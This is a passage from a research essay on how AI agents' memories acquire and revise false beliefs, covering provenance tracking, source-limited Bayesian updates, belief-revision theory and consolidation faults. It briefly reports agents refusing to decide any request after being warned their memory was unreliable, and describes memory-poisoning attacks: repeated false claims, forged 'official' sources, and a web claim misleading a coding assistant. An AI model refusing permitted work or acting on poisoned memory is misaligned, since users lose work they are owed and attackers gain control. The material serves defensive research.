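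Finally, the word "capture" suggests that somebody benefits. The definition of regulatory capture that Kwak starts from requires an industry that intends to turn regulation to its own advantage. Some AI cases have a beneficiary, such as a company that plants praise for its product in an assistant's memory. But nobody gains when an agent avoids a working conversion service. The Iraq case may be closer to this kind of error, because the commission found no evidence that political pressure had influenced the assessments. That finding relied partly on the analysts' own accounts, however. Some remedies for regulatory capture, such as limits on moving between government and industry, work by weakening the beneficiary's influence, so they don't help when an agent has misled itself.

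## Does recording where a belief came from help?

The analysts who assessed Iraq's weapons often couldn't tell whether several reports came from one source. An agent's memory can keep this information because software handles every entry and can record its provenance, meaning where the claim came from and which steps it passed through. That record can stop an agent from counting one observation several times, as long as it survives consolidation and the software uses it.

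### What a provenance record contains

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how agents record their work, recommends that every memory entry include the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote it, the supporting evidence, the operation that produced it (such as summarising), a confidence level and a history of changes. The record should also distinguish raw observations from extracted facts, inferences and revisions. Keeping the original wording also makes sense, since memory software may drop a hedge or the speaker's name.

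For the report-writing agent, part of the record might look like this:

| Entry | Kind | Date | Wording | Derived from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Tool result | 3 March | "Request timed out" | – |
| N1 | Conclusion | 3 March | "The service is broken" | T1 |
| N2 | Session note | 4 March | "Took the slower route, which worked, because the service is broken" | N1 |
| N3 | Session note | 6 March | "Service still broken, slower route again" | N1 |
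| N4 | Summary | 9 March | "The service fails repeatedly" | N1, N2, N3 |
| N5 | Rule | 10 March | "Never use the conversion service" | N4 |

Software can follow these links back to the observations at the start. The origins of a derived claim are the union of its parents' origins:

origins(N4) = origins(N1) ∪ origins(N2) ∪ origins(N3) = {T1}

A union contains each member once, however many paths lead to it. All five notes originate from T1, so they count as one timeout, and the odds that the service is broken are 3 to 1 instead of 243 to 1. If a second timeout, T2, occurred a week later, the set would be {T1, T2} and the odds 9 to 1. Timeouts closer together would deserve less weight.

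The links need to connect claims, not whole notes. N2 contains the old claim about the service and a new observation, that the slower route worked. Software that treated N2 as a single item would either discard the observation or count the old claim again.

Some links between a belief and its source are more reliable than others. Software can log which entries were in the prompt when a model wrote a summary, but whether those entries support the summary is a matter of judgement. *From Agent Traces to Trust* ranks links declared by the agent itself as the weakest, because a model can cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. None of the memory systems in the survey fully handled conflicts between entries or fully checked memories against their evidence. Storing a lineage is at least feasible, since *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) describes a commercial system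 that keeps every revision unchanged and links conclusions to their evidence.

### Limiting what a class of source can contribute

Tracing origins removes copies, but the agent still has to decide how much weight the remaining evidence deserves. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, describes a memory called Nous that can set a limit for each class of source. For each attribute, such as the status of the conversion service, Nous stores the probability of every possible value. A new claim changes these probabilities in three steps:

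1. A language model scores how confident the wording is, from 0 to 1. "Maybe" lowers the score and "confirmed" raises it.
2. The software looks up the limit for the channel that delivered the claim, such as a web page or a tool, and sets the claim's reliability r to the lower of the two numbers: r = min(channel limit, wording score).
3. It applies Bayes' rule, new p(v) = L(v) × old p(v) / Σ L(u) × old p(u), where the sum runs over all n possible values. L is r for the value that the claim supports and (1 − r)/(n − 1) for each of the others.

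If the only possible values are "working" and "broken", a claim with reliability r multiplies the odds in its favour by r/(1 − r). A reliability of 0.75 triples the odds, as the timeout did, and a reliability of 0.5 leaves them unchanged. Suppose reliability is capped at 0.75 for tool results and 0.5 for the agent's own notes. One timeout would then raise the odds of a fault from even to 3 to 1, and any number of confident notes about it would not change them.

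Bayes' rule adds little if every claim is given the same reliability. Singh compared the full system with a version that always replaced the old value with the latest one. The test used 385 questions about three conversations from LoCoMo, a standard benchmark for long-term memory. With the simpler version, the average score from a language-model judge rose from 69.6 to 72.5, while a stricter score based on matching words fell from 36.8 to 36.3. Singh's explanation is that the benchmark rarely contains conflicting claims of different quality. A good score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a memory resists false beliefs.

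The method did better on 60 short scenarios that Singh wrote to include false or outdated claims. In four of the five types of scenario, confidently worded claims were usually true. Nous identified the current value every time in these four types, using reliability scores based on wording alone. A language model that read all the statements was right 90% of the time, and a rule that always picks the latest value was right 67% of the time. In the fifth type, the true claim was hedged and the false one was confident, and Nous was wrong every time.

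Wording is easy to fake. When Singh phrased false claims in an authoritative style, the claims scored 0.96 on average. The same could happen without an attacker if consolidation had already turned a passing remark into a flat statement of fact. This is why each channel has a limit that doesn't depend on wording.

Singh tested the limit in a simulation. Four trusted observations established a belief, and an attacker then repeated a false alternative through a channel with a limit of 0.2. The table shows how often the false value won over 400 trials for each combination.

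| Memory rule | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest value wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of stored claims | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability from wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reliability limited by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros in the last row follow from the formula. With two possible values and a reliability of 0.2, each false claim multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.2/0.8, or a quarter, so repeating it makes it less believable. The formula therefore also treats a low-trust source as one that is usually wrong. If the trusted observations had a reliability of 0.9, seven true statements from such a source would outweigh four trusted observations that agreed with them. Software could avoid this by never letting a claim lower its own odds of being true.

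The limit can also reduce accuracy. When true corrections arrived through a channel with a limit of 0.3, accuracy in the scenarios with contradictions fell from 100% to 54%. The defence also depends on the limit chosen. Singh reports that the defence held at limits up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, where each claim adds a little support and enough repetition can establish it. By the same formula, a belief with three possible values would be vulnerable at any limit above a third.

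The defence failed completely when the false claim passed through a trusted tool and took on the tool's higher limit. It worked again when the claim kept the limit of its original source, but Singh did not build software to track this. He also supplied the correct limit for every channel and used only constructed data. He tested the defence against attackers, so the idea that a limit on an agent's own notes would prevent capture remains untested.

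### When shared ancestry is suspected but unknown

Old entries and notes from other systems may have no recorded lineage, so an agent can count the same evidence twice without knowing it. Engineers who combine data from many sensors have long faced this problem, which they call "data incest". *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, simulates a small example. One sensor sends its data both to a central node and to a second node, which merges them with another sensor's data and passes on the result. The central node therefore receives the first sensor's data twice and reports less uncertainty than it should. An agent that reads both a log and a summary of that log can become overconfident in the same way.

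In the tutorial, removing one connection solves the problem. *A graph theoretic approach to data incest management in network centric warfare* (McLaughlin, Evans and Krishnamurthy, 2005) uses a graph of the changing delays in a network to manage the problem. But in large networks that exchange processed estimates, tracking who contributed what quickly becomes impossible, according to *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024). Covariance intersection, which Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann published in 1997, combines estimates without this information.

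Suppose two notes estimate how long a conversion takes. Each gives 30 seconds with a variance of 4, which corresponds to a typical error of two seconds. The usual formula for independent estimates adds the inverses of the variances:

1/P = 1/P₁ + 1/P₂ = 1/4 + 1/4, so P = 2

If the second note is a copy of the first, the true variance is still 4 and the agent has become overconfident. With ten copies, the formula would give a variance of 0.4. Covariance intersection instead uses weights that add up to 1:

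1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂ = ω/4 + (1 − ω)/4, so P = 4

The result is the same for any ω between 0 and 1. The agent keeps its estimate of 30 seconds and doesn't become more certain of it, however many copies it reads. If the variances differed, the method would keep the more certain estimate. It can do better than that when the estimates cover several quantities and each is precise where the other is vague.

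Forsling and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if no estimate understates its uncertainty. If an earlier summary counted one timeout five times, the method will preserve that summary's overconfidence.

*On Pooling-Based Track Fusion Strategies* (2024) describes a generalisation to other probability distributions, which takes a weighted geometric mean. For a yes-or-no belief, this means raising each set of odds to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplying the results. Five notes that each put the odds of a fault at 3 to 1, with equal weights, give

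(3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3)^(1/5) = 3

The combined odds are 3 to 1, which is correct if all five notes come from one timeout. If they came from five separate timeouts, the correct odds would be 243 to 1, and the method would have discarded real evidence. *State Estimation* (2026) calls this pessimism the main drawback of covariance intersection.

The agent should average only the notes that might share an origin, then multiply the result by any independent evidence. Suppose it receives a status report that is 20 times more likely if the service works. The odds of a fault are then 3 to 20, or a 13% chance, the same as if the agent had counted the timeout once. If the agent instead averaged the report with the five notes, giving each equal weight, the chance of a fault would still be 60%, and more copies of the note would push it higher. So even a rough record that separates the agent's own notes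 from outside reports is valuable.

### Lineage lost in consolidation

Consolidation can easily destroy this record, because it merges many entries into one. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults found while preparing a memory system for IBM's products. The system merges short lessons from an agent's past tasks into guidelines and counts the lessons behind each one. An early version rebuilt each guideline's record from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count. The other fault was that a lesson was counted twice whenever the language model listed it twice in one merge.

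The researchers addressed this by requiring the counts after a merge to add up to the number of lessons before it. The software checks this total and carries over unchanged any lesson that the model leaves out. In one case, 290 lessons became 191 guidelines whose counts still added up to 290.

This is the best reply to the objection, but a count isn't enough to prevent double counting. If the report-writing agent's five notes were merged into one guideline with a count of five, the count would be correct, but the guideline would still look better supported than it is. The software has to carry forward the set of origins and check that none is missing.

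Keeping the detail can also improve performance. DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate was 9.5 percentage points higher with all 191 guidelines than with no memory, but only 2.9 points higher with a compressed set of twelve. A weaker model did better with about 29 selected guidelines than with all 199, so the software may need to store more guidelines than it shows the model.

### Source labels that a model ignores

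A complete record doesn't help if the model reads "according to a user" and still treats the claim as established, as most of Kwon's agents did. It is better for software to apply the record before the model sees the claim. In Nous, the channel's limit affects the stored probability, so the model doesn't have to decide how much weight to give a label. Singh tested this by giving a simple coding assistant a false claim from the web that a project had changed its database. The claim misled the assistant every time the assistant read the stored statements directly, and never when it used Nous.

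*MemLineage* (2026) uses the record of where an entry came from to decide which actions to allow. Its software refuses certain sensitive actions if the context behind them includes an entry that derives too strongly from an untrusted source. The model can't override this refusal, even if it misreads the entry's label.

Both methods work only on claims that pass through them. If the agent also reads the original notes in an old summary, they can still influence it. Converting text into attributes and values also loses some information. When Singh tested this on 30 facts about a software project, the share of questions the memory could answer fell from 100% to 97%, and he expects a real search system to lose more.

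### Wrong and forged sources

Knowing where a claim came from is not enough to establish that it is true. Jayaram and colleagues describe a rule that many of an agent's own lessons supported. Some services return long lists one page at a time, and the rule was to keep requesting pages until one had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and missed the rest. The agent had completed the same task without the rule.

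The researchers corrected the rule by hand, telling the agent to set the limit itself and continue until a page came back empty. The task then succeeded. They concluded that support measures how often a lesson recurs, not whether it is correct, and said they wouldn't run such a memory unattended without some signal of correctness or age.

Provenance can at most limit the damage from an honest error. Once someone discovers that a source was wrong, the links show which summaries, rules and decisions may need review. The Defense Intelligence Agency could have used such a list when it discredited a source whose claims had already entered other reports.

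Forgery has a more direct remedy. Under Li and colleagues' rule for admitting claims to a shared memory, relabelling a false copy as an official document was enough to get it accepted. *MemLineage* signs each entry cryptographically and records it in a log that allows only additions, which makes it harder to change an entry's origin unnoticed. But a valid signature shows only who made a statement, not whether it is true. Such protection also seems rare, as *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no report of it in the monitoring systems it reviewed.

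### Beliefs that pass through actions

The hardest objection is that a record linking only documents can miss error reproduction. After ten sessions of avoiding the conversion service, the agent could write a rule to always use the slower route and cite ten real successes. Tracing the rule's sources would never lead back to the timeout, even though the old note caused the agent to choose that route each time.

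*From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes derivation, in which one text comes from another, from causal dependence, in which an action would have been different without some earlier entry. A false memory can cause an action without supporting any claim. Ordinary logs, however detailed, usually can't establish causal dependence, and the agent's own explanation isn't reliable evidence of it either.

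Software can at least record which notes were in the context window when the agent acted. Wang and colleagues used records like these to identify the "parents" of new rules. The records link each action to too many notes, because most notes in a window have no effect on any given action, but they give an engineer a list of possible causes to test by rerunning the session without one of them. If, over several runs of each version, the agent avoids the conversion service when the note is present and calls it when the note is absent, the note caused the avoidance. The ten successes are still good evidence that the slower route works, but they are not evidence that the conversion service fails.

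The survey recommends funding session replay before more detailed logs. But replays are expensive, and they need an environment that engineers can restore to its earlier state, which is difficult with a live service. They also can't recover the results of calls the agent never made. The date may be the most useful field in the record for that problem. If the agent has written about the service for months but the latest direct observation is still a timeout on 3 March, software can flag the belief for a new test without knowing whether it is false.

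## Which procedures let a system revise a belief it relies on?

Suppose the report-writing agent retests the conversion service and the call succeeds. The agent should stop believing that the service is broken, but it also has a rule, a schedule and months of notes that assume a fault. Belief revision means changing these as well, while keeping whatever in them is still true. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on this problem decades before language models existed, and some recent memory systems use their ideas.

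### Changing as little as possible

The standard theory of belief revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, and takes the name AGM from their initials. It represents what someone believes as a set of sentences K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes three ways to change K:

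- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and adds nothing.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes other sentences if necessary, so that the result doesn't contradict itself.

A revision amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion:

K \* p = (K ÷ not-p) + p

To accept that the service works, the agent first stops believing that it doesn't, then adds the new belief.

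Contraction, or removing a belief, is the hard part. Suppose the agent believes that a call timed out, that a timeout means a fault, and therefore that the service has a fault. Deleting only the conclusion achieves nothing, because the other two beliefs still imply it. The agent must also give up one of those, and logic alone doesn't determine which. AGM's guiding idea is to keep as much as possible and, where there is a choice, to give up the less "entrenched" belief, meaning the one that matters less to the rest. An agent would sensibly treat raw records as more entrenched than conclusions, so here it should keep the belief that the call timed out and give up the belief that a timeout means a fault.

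The preference for small changes protects true beliefs, but it could also protect false ones. If a dozen plans depend on the supposed fault, dismissing the successful call as a fluke changes much less than giving up the belief in the fault and all the plans. A system that ranked beliefs by how much depended on them would be least likely to revise the errors that most affected its other beliefs and plans.

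### Withdrawing whatever rested on the belief

Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, described programs that record a justification for each belief, so that they can efficiently update the others when someone retracts a hypothesis. For the report-writing agent, the record might look like this:

| Belief | Justification |
|---|---|
| A. The call on 3 March timed out | Observed |
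| B. The timeout meant a fault | Assumed |
| C. The service is broken | A and B |
| D. Reports must take the slower route | C |
| E. Each report needs an extra hour | D |
| F. Reports go in the client's folder | Client's instruction |

When the agent withdraws B, C loses its only justification, so the software withdraws C, then D, then E. It keeps A and F. If C had also rested on an outage notice from the provider, C, D and E would all have stayed. If the extra hour causes trouble, the software can also work backwards from E to the assumption behind it.

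Doyle's programs also required beliefs to be well founded, which rules out circular support. A truth maintenance system drops two beliefs that justify only each other, because neither traces back to an observation or an accepted assumption. By contrast, Gemini's list of goals and its summary of the Pokémon game could each sustain the other.

These programs reasoned in explicit steps and could log each one. A language model may write "take the slower route" without stating which beliefs led it there, and lineage records supply only part of that information. Something else must also decide when the agent should withdraw B, because truth maintenance only works out the consequences of that decision.

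### A memory service built on AGM

Park's March 2026 paper applies AGM to Kumiho, a commercial memory service. The paper comes from the company that offers the service. For each topic, Kumiho stores a series of versions that never change and a movable label such as "current". To revise a belief, the software writes a new version, links it to the old one and moves the label. To drop a belief without replacing it, which AGM calls contraction, the software removes the label or marks the topic as deprecated. Either step hides the belief from the agent's normal searches, but an engineer can still find the old version and restore it.

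Park offers proofs that these operations satisfy five basic AGM rules and two further rules that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed for finite stores of beliefs. One AGM rule requires the store to contain the new belief after a revision, and another requires the store to stay consistent. Whether the operations satisfy two more AGM rules remains open. Park rejects a rule called Recovery, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restore everything lost in between. In an automated test, the software followed the claimed rules in all 49 scenarios.

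That test shows that the software meets its specification, not that agents using it lose false beliefs sooner. The guarantee of consistency is also limited, because the proof treats any two separately stored facts as logically independent. "Conversion service: broken" and "PDF tool: working" therefore never count as a contradiction, even if both describe the same service. Park leaves it to the agent to find every entry that conflicts with a new one. An agent that fails to recognise contrary evidence could easily fail at this step.

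Kumiho's contraction can remove too little because it affects only entries that state the unwanted belief outright. For example, if the memory separately records a timeout and the assumption that timeouts mean faults, deleting "the service is broken" leaves both, and the model can draw the same conclusion again.

It can also remove too much, because withdrawing one claim hides every other claim stored in the same version. Hansson's rule of Relevance is supposed to prevent this by allowing a system to remove a belief only if that belief helped support the unwanted one. Park's proof fails for versions that contain several unrelated facts because, as Park concedes, putting such a fact back would not restore the withdrawn belief. This problem disappears if each entry contains a single fact, which Kumiho allows.

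Kumiho can also follow links from a withdrawn belief to the conclusions that depend on it. This resembles truth maintenance, but Kumiho mainly lists the conclusions for someone to reconsider. Park compares this with other memory products available in early 2026, including Kumiho's competitors Letta and Mem0. Letta keeps an agent's memory files under version control and can detect conflicting edits, but it doesn't identify other files that depend on a changed belief. Mem0 uses a language model to resolve conflicts.

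The service scored 93.3% on LoCoMo-Plus, a test of long-term recall, in Park's own run, and in the mid-80s when the benchmark's team repeated it. But the test measures whether a system remembers a relevant constraint, which it can do perfectly even when what it remembers is false.

### Keeping rival explanations

An agent may find it easier to give up a belief if its memory already contains an alternative. BeliefMem, which stores several candidate conclusions with a confidence score for each, provides some evidence for this. When Liao and colleagues reduced its memory to the single most likely conclusion for each question, success on household tasks fell from 59.9% to 28.7%. When they kept all the candidates but hid the scores, success fell only to 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from seeing the alternatives. However, the memory held expert demonstrations, so the alternatives may have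 helped by adding information about the tasks rather than by correcting errors.

Because one contrary observation cuts a score to 0.25, BeliefMem can also switch repeatedly between opposite conclusions. After a successful call, it stores "the service works" with a score of at least 0.7. If the next call times out, the software may count this as support for a fault with a strength of 0.7. The score for "broken" then rises from 0.25 to 0.78, and the score for "works" drops to 0.25. Liao and colleagues criticise ordinary memories for reversing themselves after every passing error, but their own rule can produce the same reversals. Unlike those memories, BeliefMem still shows the agent both conclusions.

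Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LAMB*, represent rival hypotheses as lists of numbers inside the model instead of text. One list holds what the hypotheses have in common, and a separate list for each hypothesis records how it differs. After every action, the software checks how well each hypothesis predicted the result:

evidence for a hypothesis = log(probability it gave the result) − average of these logs over all hypotheses

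Suppose one hypothesis is that a service is broken and succeeds on 10% of calls, and the other is that it works and succeeds on 70%. A successful call then gives "works" a value of about +0.97 and "broken" about −0.97. A trained network uses these values to update the hypotheses and their weights. Rereading an old note about a timeout is not a new result, so this calculation provides no grounds for counting the same timeout twice.

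Ding and colleagues' agent completed 92.5% of tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, and 83.5% in ScienceWorld. The best of the other agents trained for these tasks reached 88.0% and 61.5%. Ding and colleagues' agent also used little computation, reading about 4,000 tokens per household task, compared with 297,000 for an untrained model of the same size that reread its full history. Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.5% of the household tasks, so the paper's claim that its agent decisively outperforms leading commercial models with full histories isn't true in every case.

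In the same comparison, BeliefMem succeeded on only 6.0% of household tasks, a tenth of the figure in its own paper. Ding and colleagues' limit of 30 steps instead of 50 probably explains little of the difference, because BeliefMem's agent still used 47.8 steps on average when they allowed it 50. They also used a model with 8 billion parameters, whereas Liao and colleagues used one with 80 billion. A memory that offers several possibilities may help only if the model is good enough to choose among them.

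LAMB has limits as a remedy for capture. Its training requires a simulator that supplies the true state of the world, and an office agent has no such simulator. It tracks beliefs only within a single task. Its hypotheses are lists of numbers, so a user can't read or delete a false one.

### Keeping records and discarding conclusions

Wang and colleagues reduce the need to revise stored conclusions by not storing any. Their method, Anti-Persistence, saves each attempt at a task with its outcome. For each new task, the software does the following:

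1. It looks up as many as ten similar tasks in a log of past outcomes.
2. It uses their results to choose how the agent should use its experience. The agent can read old attempts as they are, or the model can turn them into patterns to imitate, a broader strategy, or warnings based on failures.
3. It retrieves about five past attempts that suit this choice.
4. If the choice calls for guidance, the model writes some for this task only.
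5. The agent carries out the task. The software then saves the new attempt and its outcome, and discards the guidance.

To make the choice in the second step, the software gives each option a score:

score = average past reward + c√(log N / n)

The average gives more weight to recent and closely related tasks, and the reward is slightly lower when writing guidance took an extra call to the model. N is the number of similar tasks found, n is how many of them used the option, and c sets the size of the second term. That term favours options with few trials, so one bad result doesn't rule an option out permanently. This counteracts the hot stove effect only for ways of using memory, not for tools such as the conversion service.

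Every task therefore goes to something close to the fresh copy used in the test for capture, which has the raw records but no earlier conclusions. The table shows success rates after ten rounds of training. The agent without memory used ReAct, a standard method.

| Model and tasks | No memory | Stored rules | Raw records | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 42.7% | 41.6% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
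| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 37.3% | 45.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, science | 9.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 84.7% | 84.4% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 38.3% | 50.7% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, science | 27.2% | 34.0% | 43.8% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, household | 72.7% | 92.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
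| Gemma-4-31B, shopping | 43.3% | 45.3% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, science | 44.2% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |

Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for raw records and 49.0% for stored rules. It did best in seven of the nine settings. Both exceptions were with Gemma, the strongest of the three models when run without memory. Storing both rules and records did better on Gemma's science tasks. On its household tasks, the best method was Reflexion, an older method in which an agent writes down lessons from its failures, which reached 98.0%. Both margins are small, and Anti-Persistence's science results with Gemma varied widely between runs.

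A more direct test kept the method of writing guidance the same and varied only whether the software saved the guidance for later tasks or discarded it. Llama's success rate on household tasks was 26.7% with saved guidance and 54.7% without it. On shopping tasks, the rates were 34.0% and 46.3%. Qwen also did better without saved guidance, by 3.3 points on household tasks and 6.7 on shopping. This is good evidence that saving the guidance did harm in these settings, but it doesn't show that its conclusions were false, since sound advice for one task can be a distraction in the next.

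The advantage also depended on a setting that controls how quickly old results lose weight when the software chooses among its options. Lowering it from the researchers' value of 0.998 to 0.990 cut Qwen's success on shopping tasks from 54.0% to 44.7%, below the 50.7% it achieved with raw records alone. The method may therefore need careful tuning to produce the same gains on other tasks.

Anti-Persistence, which writes guidance afresh instead of saving it, made the fewest model calls per task on average of the four designs with memory. It sometimes skipped the guidance, and in some settings the agent finished in fewer steps. The main drawback is that the agent also discards its correct conclusions and has to work them out again. The method also doesn't guarantee that an error will go away. If the report-writing agent's records include one timeout and no later calls to the service, the model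 could derive the same warning before every task without ever saving it.

### Critics and resets

A critic can look for errors while the agent is still working. *Research Notes* (2025), an anonymous account of running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on Pokémon Red, explains why its author added one. o3 was a few squares off about where some Poké Balls lay and spent hundreds of actions searching the wrong spot, although the screen showed nothing there. The author suspects that o3's better memory for its context made it more likely to get stuck. Extra instructions were not enough to fix this. Claude 3.7 had the same problem but more often noticed that its earlier claims were nonsense.

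Each time the software summarised the context, a second model call, the critic, checked whether the player seemed stuck and offered hints. The hints sometimes got the player out of a loop, but occasionally the critic accepted a false claim from the conversation and passed it on. The author judges that the critic helped more than it hurt, but gives no counts. Google's reviewer in the other Pokémon project had the same weakness.

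*Research Notes* also suggests wiping the context completely every thousand steps if the player hasn't left its location, but doesn't report a test of this. A less drastic reset would give the raw records to a fresh copy of the model and have it review the agent's conclusions. Khullar and colleagues' results support this, because moving the review to a fresh context removed most of the leniency that models showed towards their own work. A fresh context wouldn't remove errors from training, such as Gemini's belief that it needed the TEA. Frequent reviews would also take a lot of time and money for an agent with a long history, because the records have to be reread each time.

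The framework in *Beyond Memory* checks every new belief before the agent adopts it. Its "Belief Sentinel" looks for contradictions among the agent's beliefs, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for conflicts with the latest observation or earlier evidence. This goes further than Estimate-Verify-Update, in which the agent makes the comparison itself. But the agent still decides what to do about the problems the Sentinel flags, so it could dismiss a real one.

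A separate mechanism detects when the agent keeps acting without getting anywhere. In simplified form, it calculates

health = 1 − P × max(S, R)

from the last few steps. P is the share of unsolved problems that stayed unsolved throughout, S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the same situation recurred. If the agent's only problem stays unsolved and four steps out of five bring no progress, health is at most 0.2. When health falls to a set threshold, the software steers the agent away from the action or cycle that isn't working. If the agent is missing information, the software requires it to look for new evidence.

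The framework achieved the best overall results on all four of the paper's benchmarks with each of three models. On household tasks, its success rate was up to 22.7% higher in relative terms than the strongest alternative's. Tests without the consistency check and the recovery mechanism indicated that both contributed. But the mechanism responds to a lack of progress, and a captured agent may be making plenty of progress. The report-writing agent still finishes every document, though by the slower route, so its health score would remain high.

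### Expiry dates and scheduled retests

An expiry date doesn't require anyone to notice a problem. BeliefMem has a mild version, which lowers an entry's priority in searches as time passes without changing its confidence score:

priority = relevance × λᵗ

Here t is the time since the last update, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Strong fading (λ = 0.1) raised success in unfamiliar households from 56.0% to 61.2%, but lowered it in familiar ones from 63.6% to 58.6%. Setting λ to 1 should have been the same as no fading, but success was 59.0% in unfamiliar households and 62.1% in familiar ones, so differences of up to three points may be chance. Because the entries came from expert demonstrations, this test measures the harm of losing useful memories better than the benefit of losing false ones.

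BeliefMem resets an entry's age to zero whenever it updates the entry, so restating an old claim makes it count as new. A system should instead count an entry's expiry date from the latest direct observation.

When a belief expires, the agent can retest it instead of deleting it. Many web programs do this with a "circuit breaker", which stops calls to a failing service and allows a trial call after a set time. The report-writing agent could retest the conversion service on the next task, then wait two tasks, then four, doubling the wait after each failure. If every call failed, the agent would make only six calls in a hundred tasks. If the service worked, the agent would have a 97% chance of at least one success within seven tasks. The evidence for scheduled retests is still limited to calculations like this and experience with ordinary software, because the experiments on agents haven't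 tested them directly.

### Letting people correct the memory

Some of the clearest successes came from people editing an agent's notes by hand. The island agent built taller towers after researchers deleted its false claim about placing blocks, and IBM's agent completed its task after researchers corrected its rule about reading long lists. In both cases, someone had already found the mistake and knew the truth, but most users have neither the time nor the knowledge to check hundreds of entries.

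Products already offer some of this control. Claude Code users can open and edit the files where it keeps notes, and chatbot companies let people view and delete stored memories. Park describes a dashboard where operators can also see a belief's history and the evidence behind it. This could help a user find the summaries and plans that a deletion would otherwise leave behind. Users can also introduce errors by replacing a correct entry with their own misconception.

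### When revision is too easy

A procedure that makes false beliefs easier to remove usually makes true ones easier to remove as well. AGM, for example, requires a revision to accept new information even when it is false. If someone falsely reported that Alice had become an admin, a memory that followed AGM would replace the correct record. Something outside the revision procedure has to screen new information first.

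Suppose the agent trusts the conversion service until it sees a certain number of timeouts in a row. The table shows how that number affects both kinds of mistake, assuming that calls are independent and time out at the same rates as before (30% for a working service, 90% for a broken one).

| Timeouts in a row before the agent gives up | Average calls before it wrongly gives up on a working service | Average calls before it notices a real fault |
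|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 14 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 51 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 586 | 6.9 |

Waiting for three timeouts instead of one delays the discovery of a real fault by fewer than three calls, but makes false alarms about fifteen times rarer. Waiting helps much less when one overload causes three timeouts within a minute, and it hardly protects against an attacker, who can forge five error messages almost as easily as one. A better rule would require agreement between independent sources, regardless of how many messages each one sends.

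Language models already change their answers without good evidence. Sokol and colleagues persuaded every model they tested to abandon an obvious fact. Training a model to be more open to correction could make this worse. Training it to doubt its memory has a different drawback. When Kwon strongly warned agents that their memory was unreliable, the agents no longer granted access by mistake, but they also refused to decide any request.

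How readily an agent should revise a belief also depends on the consequences of checking it. A wrong guess about the conversion service causes one timeout, so the agent can try the service. It can't check Alice's clearance by granting her access, so it needs a second source, such as the staff directory in Kwon's test.
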